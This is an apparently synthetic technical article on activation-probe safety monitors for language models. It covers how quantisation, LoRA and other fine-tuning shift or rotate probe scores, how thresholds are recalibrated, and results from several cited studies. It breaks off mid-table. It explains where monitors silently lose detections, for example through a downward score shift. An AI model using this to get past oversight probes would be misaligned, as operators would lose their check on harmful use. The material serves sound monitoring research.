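# Activation-based safety monitors after model updates: how they degrade, how they are recalibrated, and what continuous monitoring requires

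## What is an activation monitor, and why is it tied to one set of weights?

An activation monitor is a safety classifier for a large language model that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its text. The monitor's main component is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that turns the activations into a single score. When the score reaches a preset threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator's system can block the request, cut off the reply or send the case for closer inspection. Researchers have built such monitors for harmful requests, deception, personal data and high-stakes conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google runs misuse probes in its Gemini models.

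Activation monitors are appealing mainly because they need little extra computation. A model already computes its activations to answer, so a linear probe adds little more than a weighted sum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that performed roughly as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation.

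The monitor depends closely on one set of weights, the learned numbers that define a particular model, because an operator fits the probe and sets the threshold on one version of that model. When someone later fine-tunes that version, compresses it to save memory or replaces it, the monitor stays the same.

### How a model produces activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so after any layer the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers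 so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is the activation that most probes read.

A 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 6,400 of these activations, and the monitor needs one score, so its designer has to choose which layer and token positions to use. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after comparing layers by cross-validation. For the position, a designer can use the last token of the prompt, average over all tokens, or weight the tokens by a learned rule. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the last position has access to the whole input, because attention runs only backwards. In the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, however,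 the last-token probe did consistently poorly and the averaging and weighting probes did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on words throughout it.

### From an activation to an alarm

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set out the recipe for a linear probe in full. Call the chosen activation for prompt x, averaged over tokens, h(x). Its components differ widely in scale, so the recipe standardises them:

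zⱼ(x) = (hⱼ(x) − mⱼ) / dⱼ

Here mⱼ and dⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of component j over the prompts used to fit the probe. The score is then

s(x) = w·z(x) + b

where w is a vector with one weight per component and b is a constant. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that harmful prompts score high and benign ones low, with a penalty that discourages large weights. Shire and Kim gave each probe 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, and held out a fifth of these to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of standardised activations, and the score measures how far along it a prompt lies.

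The operator chooses the threshold T using a separate set of benign prompts. For a 1% false-alarm target, the operator scores 1,000 of these prompts and sets T to about the tenth-highest score, so that at most 1% of them reach it.

Ten prompts are too few to fix the false-alarm rate precisely. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if the threshold T is the r-th highest of m independent benign scores, the share of future benign inputs scoring above T follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. With r = 10 and m = 1,000, the true false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of falling between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%, even if the model has not changed. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% has to set T at the fifth-highest score instead. With fewer than 299 benign prompts, even the highest score is too low a threshold to give that confidence.

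By the end of this procedure the operator has fixed rather a lot:

- the layer, and the exact quantity captured there. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live traffic, warns that in the serving engine vLLM a naive hook on Llama-type models captures the MLP's output instead of the residual stream;
- the token position, or the rule for averaging over tokens;
- the means mⱼ and standard deviations dⱼ;
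- the probe's weights w and constant b;
- the threshold T;
- the prompt format, including the chat template, which wraps a user's message in markers and sometimes adds a system prompt.

A frozen monitor keeps all of these after an update, but they may not fit the new activations, even if the model's behaviour has not changed. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it and adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation R would turn every activation h into Rh. A frozen probe would still take the dot product of each activation with its old direction w, but it would need the direction Rw to recover its old scores.

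Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, and much of the old activation geometry may survive it. No ordinary update rotates the whole activation space. But the usual training objectives score the model's outputs and don't constrain its activations to stay where they were when the probe was trained. How far the activations move has to be measured.

Changing the hardware, by contrast, seems to have little effect on a monitor. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B weights on two types of GPU. The activations were bit-for-bit identical at only one of the 17 layers they examined, yet the false-alarm rate at the frozen threshold stayed within 0.3% of its original value at every layer.

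### Separation and operating point

Four measures recur throughout the literature on these monitors, and a toy case is enough to define them. Suppose a probe gives ten benign prompts and five harmful prompts these scores:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Benign | −3.1, −2.6, −2.2, −1.9, −1.5, −1.2, −0.8, −0.3, 0.4, 1.6 |
| Harmful | −0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 2.1, 3.0 |

With the threshold at 1.6, one benign prompt in ten reaches it, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Two harmful prompts in five reach it, so the true-positive rate is 40%. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the false-positive rate to 20% and the true-positive rate to 80%.

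AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 45 of the 50 harmful–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90 regardless of the threshold T. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every benign one.

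Operators can tolerate few false alarms, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the low false-positive rates this requires. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and their best language-model monitor detected 55%.

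Gao reports a worse result for a monitor meant to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Part of the difficulty is that Gao set the budget per task, with ten attempts at each task. If the attempts were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would compound to 40% per task. A per-task budget therefore requires a much stricter threshold than one would expect from the attempt-level AUROC.

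The word "calibration" also has a second meaning in machine learning. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a score s into a number between 0 and 1, and a classifier has good probability calibration if, for example, about 80% of the prompts to which it assigns 0.8 are harmful. Shire and Kim distinguish this from the operating point. Doubling every score and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged but changes every probability except those at exactly one half. A monitor can therefore keep its 1% false-positive rate even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues had probes of roughly this sort. A probability of 0.5 did not reliably mark uncertain cases, so they used distance from the median score to select those cases for a second check.

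### What counts as an update

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it costs less to run. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic 8-bit method: divide the weights in a block by the largest absolute value among them, multiply by 127 and round to whole numbers. In a block whose largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 31, which the model converts back to about 0.1220 when it runs. This changes almost every weight, but none by much. Common variants include GPTQ, AWQ and NF4, which uses 4 bits with levels spaced to suit normally distributed weights. These three compress only the weights, while W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits.

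Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves an existing weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The adapter therefore takes little storage, but its effect on the activations can still be large.

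An operator can keep such adapters separate from the base model and swap them as needed. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system for serving thousands of them at once, and a monitor on such a server reads activations produced by different effective weights for each adapter. The operator can also merge an adapter into the base model by storing W₀ + BA as a single matrix. Apart from rounding, the merged model computes the same function as the base model with the separate adapter. QLoRA trains a 16-bit adapter on top of a base model already compressed to 4 bits, so both the rounding from compression and the learned change affect the activations.

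Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often does this in stages, starting with supervised training on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, and then sometimes reinforcement learning. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The old probe will at least run on a distilled successor that keeps the architecture of the model it started from. If the successor has shorter vectors, w has the wrong length and the probe cannot produce a score.

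A version release may combine several of these changes with others that don't involve the weights. Of the 18 numbered pairs of public checkpoints in Shire and Kim's study, seven differed in the model's configuration, such as how it encodes token positions or how much text it accepts. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 introduced a new tokeniser. Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the two models' vectors differ in size.

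In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that frozen probes seldom lost much separation after quantisation but often did after fine-tuning.

### The alternative: classifying the text

A text classifier avoids the problem almost entirely. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. It gives a prompt the same score before and after the monitored model changes, because the score doesn't depend on anything inside that model. Its scores on replies can still drift if the new model writes differently. As Khatri notes, it also works when the operator can use the monitored model only through an API and can't access its activations.

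A text classifier has no access to the model's internal state, which can differ from what the model writes. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each prompt contained evidence that contradicted common sense, such as a stipulation that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the activations recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. A probe can also act earlier than a classifier of replies, because its signal is available before the model writes anything.

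As Gao points out, when the weights are fixed and the computation is deterministic, an activation is a function of the input. It therefore adds no information to the input, and a reader with the whole input and unlimited ability could do at least as well from the text alone. Real monitors have limited ability and resources, so it helps them a great deal that the model has already extracted the relevant features. This seems to be the advantage of a probe, and it is fragile because the probe relies on the model's own processing, which an update can change.

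### A changed model or changed inputs

Monitors also fail on unmodified models. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, and that multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) remained difficult. In those cases the model still maps text to activations as it did at calibration, but the text is of kinds that the monitor's training prompts did not cover. A model update changes the mapping, so even the prompts used to set the threshold can receive new scores. The two problems need different experiments. To isolate the effect of an update, Duan, and separately Shire and Kim, score the same prompts on both the old model and the new one.

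A model update can change the chat template as well as the weights, which makes their effects on a monitor harder to tell apart. If the new release wraps the same user message in a different system prompt, the model receives different tokens. This happened in three of the updates that Shire and Kim measured, including the one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they did not separate the two effects. When an operator adopts a release together with its template, both effects reach the monitor.

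## What does a weight change do to a monitor's scores?

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activation components, so the effect of an update on the score follows from how the activations move. Suppose prompt x has activation h(x) in the old model and h(x) + Δ(x) in the new one. The frozen monitor still subtracts the old means mⱼ and divides by the old standard deviations dⱼ. The means and the constant b cancel when one takes the difference between the two scores:

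s_new(x) − s_old(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ Δⱼ(x) / dⱼ = v·Δ(x), where vⱼ = wⱼ / dⱼ

The vector v is the probe's weight vector expressed in the units of the raw activations. When a weight change moves an activation, the score changes by the length of v times the component of that movement along v. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that movement at right angles to v, however large, does not affect the score.

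An activation with 4,096 components can move in 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the probe direction v, so most movement has little effect on the probe's score. In every LoRA fine-tune of Mistral-7B that Shire and Kim ran, the average benign activation moved almost at right angles to v. The cosine of the angle between the movement and v ranged from −0.003 to 0.059. For a random direction, the cosine would average about 0.012 in absolute value.

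Even when only a small fraction of the movement in activations is along the probe direction, it can be enough to affect a monitor's scores. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average activation on benign prompts had moved by 51 standardised units, with a shift of about 2.1 along the probe direction. Standardised activations have an average variance of 1 per direction, so 2.1 is large compared with the ordinary differences between prompts. The share of harmful prompts flagged at the old threshold rose by 27 percentage points. The same number of steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved the benign average by 29 units but only about 0.04 along the probe direction, and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose by 4 points.

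### Four effects on the scores

The movement Δ(x) differs from prompt to prompt. Its effect on a monitor depends on how it changes the distributions of benign and harmful scores. Four effects are worth separating, although one update can cause several at once.

| Effect of the update | AUROC | Rates at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift: every score moves by the same amount | Unchanged | Both rise or both fall |
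| Change in spread: scores stretch out or bunch together | Unchanged if one stretch applies to all scores, but usually changes if the classes stretch differently | Usually change |
| Rotation: the difference between the average harmful and benign activations turns away from the probe direction | Usually falls | True positives usually fall, while false positives depend on where the benign scores end up |
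| Loss of signal: the new model separates the two classes less well in every direction | Falls | The monitor detects less at any given false-positive rate |

A rotation and a loss of signal can look identical in the frozen probe's scores, because both make the harmful and benign scores overlap more. After a rotation, a newly trained probe can find the class difference in its new direction, but if the signal is gone, no linear probe at that layer can recover it.

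Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, used artificial data in 64 dimensions to compare a shift with a weakened signal. A large shift left the AUROC unchanged at 0.804, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%. Shrinking the signal-carrying component to 0.3 of its original size lowered the AUROC to 0.670. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to the weakened signal.

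To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. A pure shift gives a slope of 1 and a perfect fit. In the weakened case, the slope was 0.45 and the fit was looser. Varshney constructed these changes by hand, so they don't show how often real updates cause each one. Quantisation could realistically cause shifts, since some schemes add a constant offset to individual activation components.

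### A worked example of a shift

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The operator sets the threshold T at 2.326, so 1% of benign prompts score at or above it.

| Change after the update | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
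| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 and the benign ones spread 1.2 times as widely | 6.4% | 88% | 0.973 |

With the upward shift, the monitor catches more harmful prompts but raises far more false alarms, about 34,000 instead of 10,000 on a million benign prompts a day. The downward shift is probably more dangerous because the share of harmful prompts that pass unflagged rises from 25% to 43%, while the main visible symptom is fewer alarms, which nobody is likely to complain about. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the differences between harmful and benign scores, and shifting every score by the same amount leaves those differences unchanged.

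The same upward shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate by a larger factor at a stricter threshold, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off faster further from the mean. A rise of 0.5 standard deviations multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8.

The last row of the table shows that the spread of the benign scores also matters. Stretching them by a factor of 1.2 would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6% even without a shift. With the shift as well, the rate rises to 6.4%, although the AUROC falls by only 0.01.

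### The two-moment formula

Real benign scores need not follow a normal distribution. In eight of the nine cases in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, the 99th percentile of the benign scores after the update was higher than a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give. Their two-moment formula therefore starts from the actual old scores and only moves and stretches them:

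s̃(x) = μ₁ + (s_old(x) − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The modelled false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts with s̃(x) ≥ T.

The ten benign scores in the previous section's toy case have a mean of −1.16. The two highest are 0.4 and 1.6, and the threshold is 1.6. If an update only raises the mean by 1, the score of 0.4 becomes 1.4, which is still below the threshold. If the update also multiplies the spread by 1.2, that score becomes 1.71 and the false-positive rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

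The formula needs benign scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change after the update but can't forecast one. Shire and Kim found that it matched the observed change in the false-positive rate in most of their cases, more often than a shift alone did.

It also treats all benign prompts alike, but fine-tuning may move activations further on some than on others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral ones.

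Uneven movement of this kind can concentrate false alarms in one part of the traffic. In the normal example, suppose that a tenth of benign traffic belongs to the fine-tune's domain and its scores rise by 2, while all other scores stay the same. The overall false-positive rate becomes 4.6%, but the rate within the domain is 37%. Applying the two-moment formula to all benign scores together gives 3.4% for the overall rate. An operator whose calibration prompts included none from that domain would measure no change.

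### A worked example of a rotation

For a rotation, it helps to picture the activations of each class as a cloud of points. Suppose both clouds are Gaussian and round, with the same standard deviation in every direction, and their centres are D standard deviations apart. If the probe points straight from the benign centre to the harmful one, then

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score does alone.

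If an update rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the frozen probe picks up only the separation along its own direction, which Tsatsos shows is D cos θ. With D = 2, a 30° rotation reduces this separation to 1.73 and lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. The AUROC falls to 0.76 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°.

At a fixed threshold, the true-positive rate can fall proportionally more than the AUROC. If the benign scores don't change, the false-positive rate stays at 1% after the 30° turn, but the true-positive rate falls from 37% to 28%. The monitor loses about a quarter of its detections, while its AUROC falls by only 0.03.

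This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- the scores of both classes are normal;
- the clouds are equally wide in every direction, and the update leaves their width alone;
- the probe initially points along the class difference;
- the class difference turns without changing length.

The assumption of round clouds matters because it makes the difference between the class averages, Δμ, the best direction for separating the two classes. For clouds that are not round, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a standard result, the Fisher discriminant, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within each class. Compared with Δμ, it gives extra weight to directions in which prompts of the same class vary little.

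A probe of this kind can be very sensitive to a small turn. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in one direction, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.2 in another, where each has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions contribute equally to the Fisher discriminant's separation, and the discriminant's AUROC is 0.977. A turn of less than 6° that removes the smaller difference halves the separation and lowers the AUROC to 0.84. The formula for round clouds would predict that the separation falls by only 0.5%. A turn of the same size the other way would raise the AUROC above 0.99. Standardising the activations evens out the spread of individual components, but the clouds may still be far from round if the components are correlated.

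The angle alone doesn't determine how much separation a monitor loses. Tsatsos measured angles of 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, and the base models' probes kept more separation on the distilled successors than the cosine of the angle predicts.

### How fine-tuning moves activations

Much of what researchers know about these movements comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming.

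Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained such dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time. They then applied the dictionaries to the chat versions of the same models. The share of variance the dictionaries failed to explain rose by 7% to 8%, with about 5% coming from the switch to chat text and only 2% to 3% from the switch of models. The features still described the chat models' activations nearly as well as the base models' activations.

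The set of active features changed much more. On roughly 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the existing features but changes which inputs activate them. They measured the overlap only on these low-similarity tokens, so it may well be higher on others.

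If feature drift is common, a probe direction could keep its meaning after an update while different prompts score highly on it. The team's case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B suggests how this could affect safety features. For the base and chat models separately, they selected the 64 features most active on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. The two lists shared only five features. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list left it at about 70%.

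This is limited evidence about monitors, because a probe for harmful requests may not rely on the features that cause refusal. The evidence that fine-tuning only rearranges old features is also incomplete. The direction built from the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the actual refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained.

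Activations can move substantially even when their cosine similarity stays high. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations before and after. The average cosine never fell below 0.96, but two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, which could be enough to move a score across a threshold. When Chopra instead compared the dictionary features active in the two models, the cosine fell as low as 0.56. Part of that contrast may come from the dictionary itself, because a feature, unlike a linear probe's score, switches on only above a cutoff, so a small movement can switch it on or off.

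The movements were also concentrated in a few directions, at least early in the network. At layer 7, after Chopra subtracted the average movement, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance, depending on the task. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. If most of the movement lies along one direction, how much a monitor degrades depends heavily on the angle between that direction and its probe's direction, so the same update could affect two monitors on the same layer very differently.

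### Do probe directions persist across training stages?

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed one probe direction through the training of OLMo 3, a model family with public checkpoints from each stage. The direction separates prompts that suggest the model is being tested from prompts that suggest ordinary use. At each stage, they recomputed it from 16 pairs of prompts by taking the difference in activations within each pair and averaging those differences.

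The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosines with the base model's direction were much lower, at 0.72 (about 44°) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Under the assumptions of the rotation example, a probe fitted to the base model would keep 72% or 83% of its separation after supervised fine-tuning and then lose almost nothing more to rotation. This result covers one concept in one model family, but it suggests that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the rotation.

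Sampling noise makes such cosines hard to interpret, since two estimates of the same direction differ if they come from different prompts. Varshney gives the cosine to expect between estimates from two halves of a dataset when the true direction is the same:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the number of activation components, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of a typical component within a class. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ρ was 61 and d was 1,536. The expected cosine is 0.982 with 89 prompts per class and 0.994 with 256.

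Varshney used this kind of baseline to test whether quantisation turns the refusal direction. After simulated 4-bit quantisation, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Within the quantised model, directions computed from different halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other. The gap was about three times the variation between random splits, so Varshney concluded that the direction had turned. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original was 0.9999 and the test detected no movement. Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 pairs at every stage, so some of the agreement between their directions may reflect the wording of those pairs.

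Differences in scale between activation components can also distort a cosine. When Tsatsos compared the class-difference directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor without rescaling the activations, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, because a few very large components dominated the result. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a stable value of about 0.82.

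If a weight change shifts the activations for harmful and benign prompts by the same amount, the shift cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other. Every score can therefore move even if the cosine between the class-difference directions before and after the change is exactly 1. The directions in OLMo 3's later stages are nearly identical, but the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold could still have changed substantially.

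## Does a frozen probe still separate harmful from benign inputs after an update?

After quantisation, a frozen probe almost always separates harmful from benign inputs about as well as before. Published results on fine-tuning disagree. Duan fine-tuned two chat models and found that the AUROC of frozen probes fell by at least 0.05 in more than 40% of cases. Tsatsos applied probes from base models to their successors after large-scale post-training, and the probes' average AUROC at the chosen layers never fell by more than 0.02. The studies used different monitoring tasks, updates and ways of building probes, and researchers have isolated the effect of only a few of these differences.

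### Quantisation compared with fine-tuning

Duan started from Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained linear probes for four monitoring tasks:

- harmfulness: whether a prompt from WildGuardMix, a public moderation dataset, carries a harmful label;
- privacy: whether a text contains personal information;
- high stakes: whether a situation is high-stakes or low-stakes, using synthetic prompts built from matched templates;
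- refusal-compliance: whether a prompt from XSTest is safe or unsafe. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

The refusal-compliance monitor is close to a second harmfulness monitor, because its labels describe the prompts and don't record whether the model refused.

Each task had up to 1,000 examples, with 30% held out for testing. The probes took the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. At each layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different random subsample of the training prompts.

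Duan tested twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation. Six came from three rank-16 LoRA adapters, each tested both as a separate adapter and merged into the weights. Duan trained one on general instructions, one on safety and refusal, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. The last update was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 versions were available only for the Qwen model, so Duan could run only 2,520 of the 2,880 planned "cells", or combinations of model, task, update, layer and subsample.

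Before the full run, Duan defined two kinds of damage. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Only probes that started with an AUROC of at least 0.75 counted, and all the probes in the completed cells met that threshold.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
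| 8-bit and NF4 quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cutoff for a big drop. When Duan varied the cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The contrast also held within each of the two models.

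The merged adapters served as a control. Merging changes only rounding, so any difference between merged and separate adapters would have come from the serving method. The median difference was zero, and only three of the 720 matched pairs had a big drop in one version but not the other. The change in weights therefore caused the drops. Because the merged and separate results are nearly identical, the merged results add almost no independent evidence.

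QLoRA appears to degrade probes more than LoRA does, and Duan takes this as a sign that quantisation becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning. But the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, whereas the LoRA figure averages over general, safety and privacy adapters. In a smaller set of cells, harmfulness probes degraded mainly after safety fine-tuning and lost only 0.017 after the privacy adapter. Some or all of QLoRA's extra degradation could therefore come from its training data. A fairer comparison would use only the safety LoRA.

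The number of cells also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 95% interval for LoRA's big-drop rate, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as independent, but the five probes at each layer shared most of their training prompts. All the fine-tuning results in the table come from eight adapters, four for each model. Duan trained the safety LoRA with three seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied between them by at most 0.024, so the result doesn't come from one unusual run. Still, 0.024 is not small compared with a median fall of 0.037.

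Duan's explanation for the contrast is that quantisation methods aim to preserve what a model computes, which often preserves its activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. This fits the geometry in the previous section, but the benchmark did not test it, because it measured where probes failed and not which directions moved. The updated models usually still contained the information needed to separate harmful from benign inputs, since probes retrained on them recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC.

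### Which monitors lose the most?

The monitoring task mattered about as much as the kind of update. Over all twelve updates, the share of big drops ranged from 57% for privacy to 8% for refusal-compliance. A third of those cells involved quantisation, which rarely caused big drops, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher. Those rates can be calculated from Duan's counts, though sometimes only as a range, because the published figures don't show how the 16 big drops after quantisation divide among three of the tasks.

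| Monitor | Median starting AUROC | Median change, all updates | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Operational failures, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% | 6% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

An operator who fine-tuned one of these models could expect its privacy monitor to get worse, but the refusal-compliance monitor would probably still work.

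Duan suggests two possible reasons for the privacy monitor's weakness but tested neither. One is that the presence of specific personal details is a narrow feature, which may lie in directions where activations vary little and that fine-tuning easily shifts. The Fisher example in the previous section shows how a small rotation can hurt a probe that relies on such directions.

The other possible cause is that some of the fine-tunes retrained the model's handling of personal information. This can't be the main cause. The privacy adapters account for 120 of the privacy monitor's 420 fine-tuning cells. Even if all 120 showed big drops, at least 224 of the other 300 (about 75%) did too.

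Part of the difference between monitors comes from the AUROC scale. The lower a monitor's starting AUROC, the more big drops it had, without exception. AUROC is compressed near 1, so a probe that starts higher has to lose more of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, the threshold for a big drop. Under the previous section's formula for round clouds, a probe that starts at 0.848 reaches that threshold after losing 19% of its separation, while one that starts at 0.993 has to lose 35%.

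Converting the median changes in the same way gives a loss of about 31% of the separation for privacy, 12% for harmfulness, 12% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. The conversion is rough because it applies a formula for normal distributions to medians taken over many probes. But it suggests that the harmfulness and high-stakes monitors were about equally fragile, and that much of the apparent gap between them comes from the scale. The privacy monitor still lost much more of its separation than the others.

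The losses were larger at low false-positive rates. For the high-stakes monitor, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of positive cases detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points, and for harmfulness that share fell by 10 points. These figures are noisy because most of the test sets had about 150 negative examples, and 1% of 150 is one or two prompts.

### From base models to their successors

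Tsatsos studied a different kind of update, the step from a base model to a chat or reasoning model. The four base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

The probes used the average activation over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, without a chat template. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words together. He trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the training data didn't include the type of prompt used in the test. He also used the training groups to choose the layer.

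Tsatsos also used 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench to test probes trained on all of XSTest. Of these prompts, 1,319 sound harmful but are benign, and 655 are toxic.

| Base model | XSTest: AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Change, chat | OR-Bench: AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Change, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
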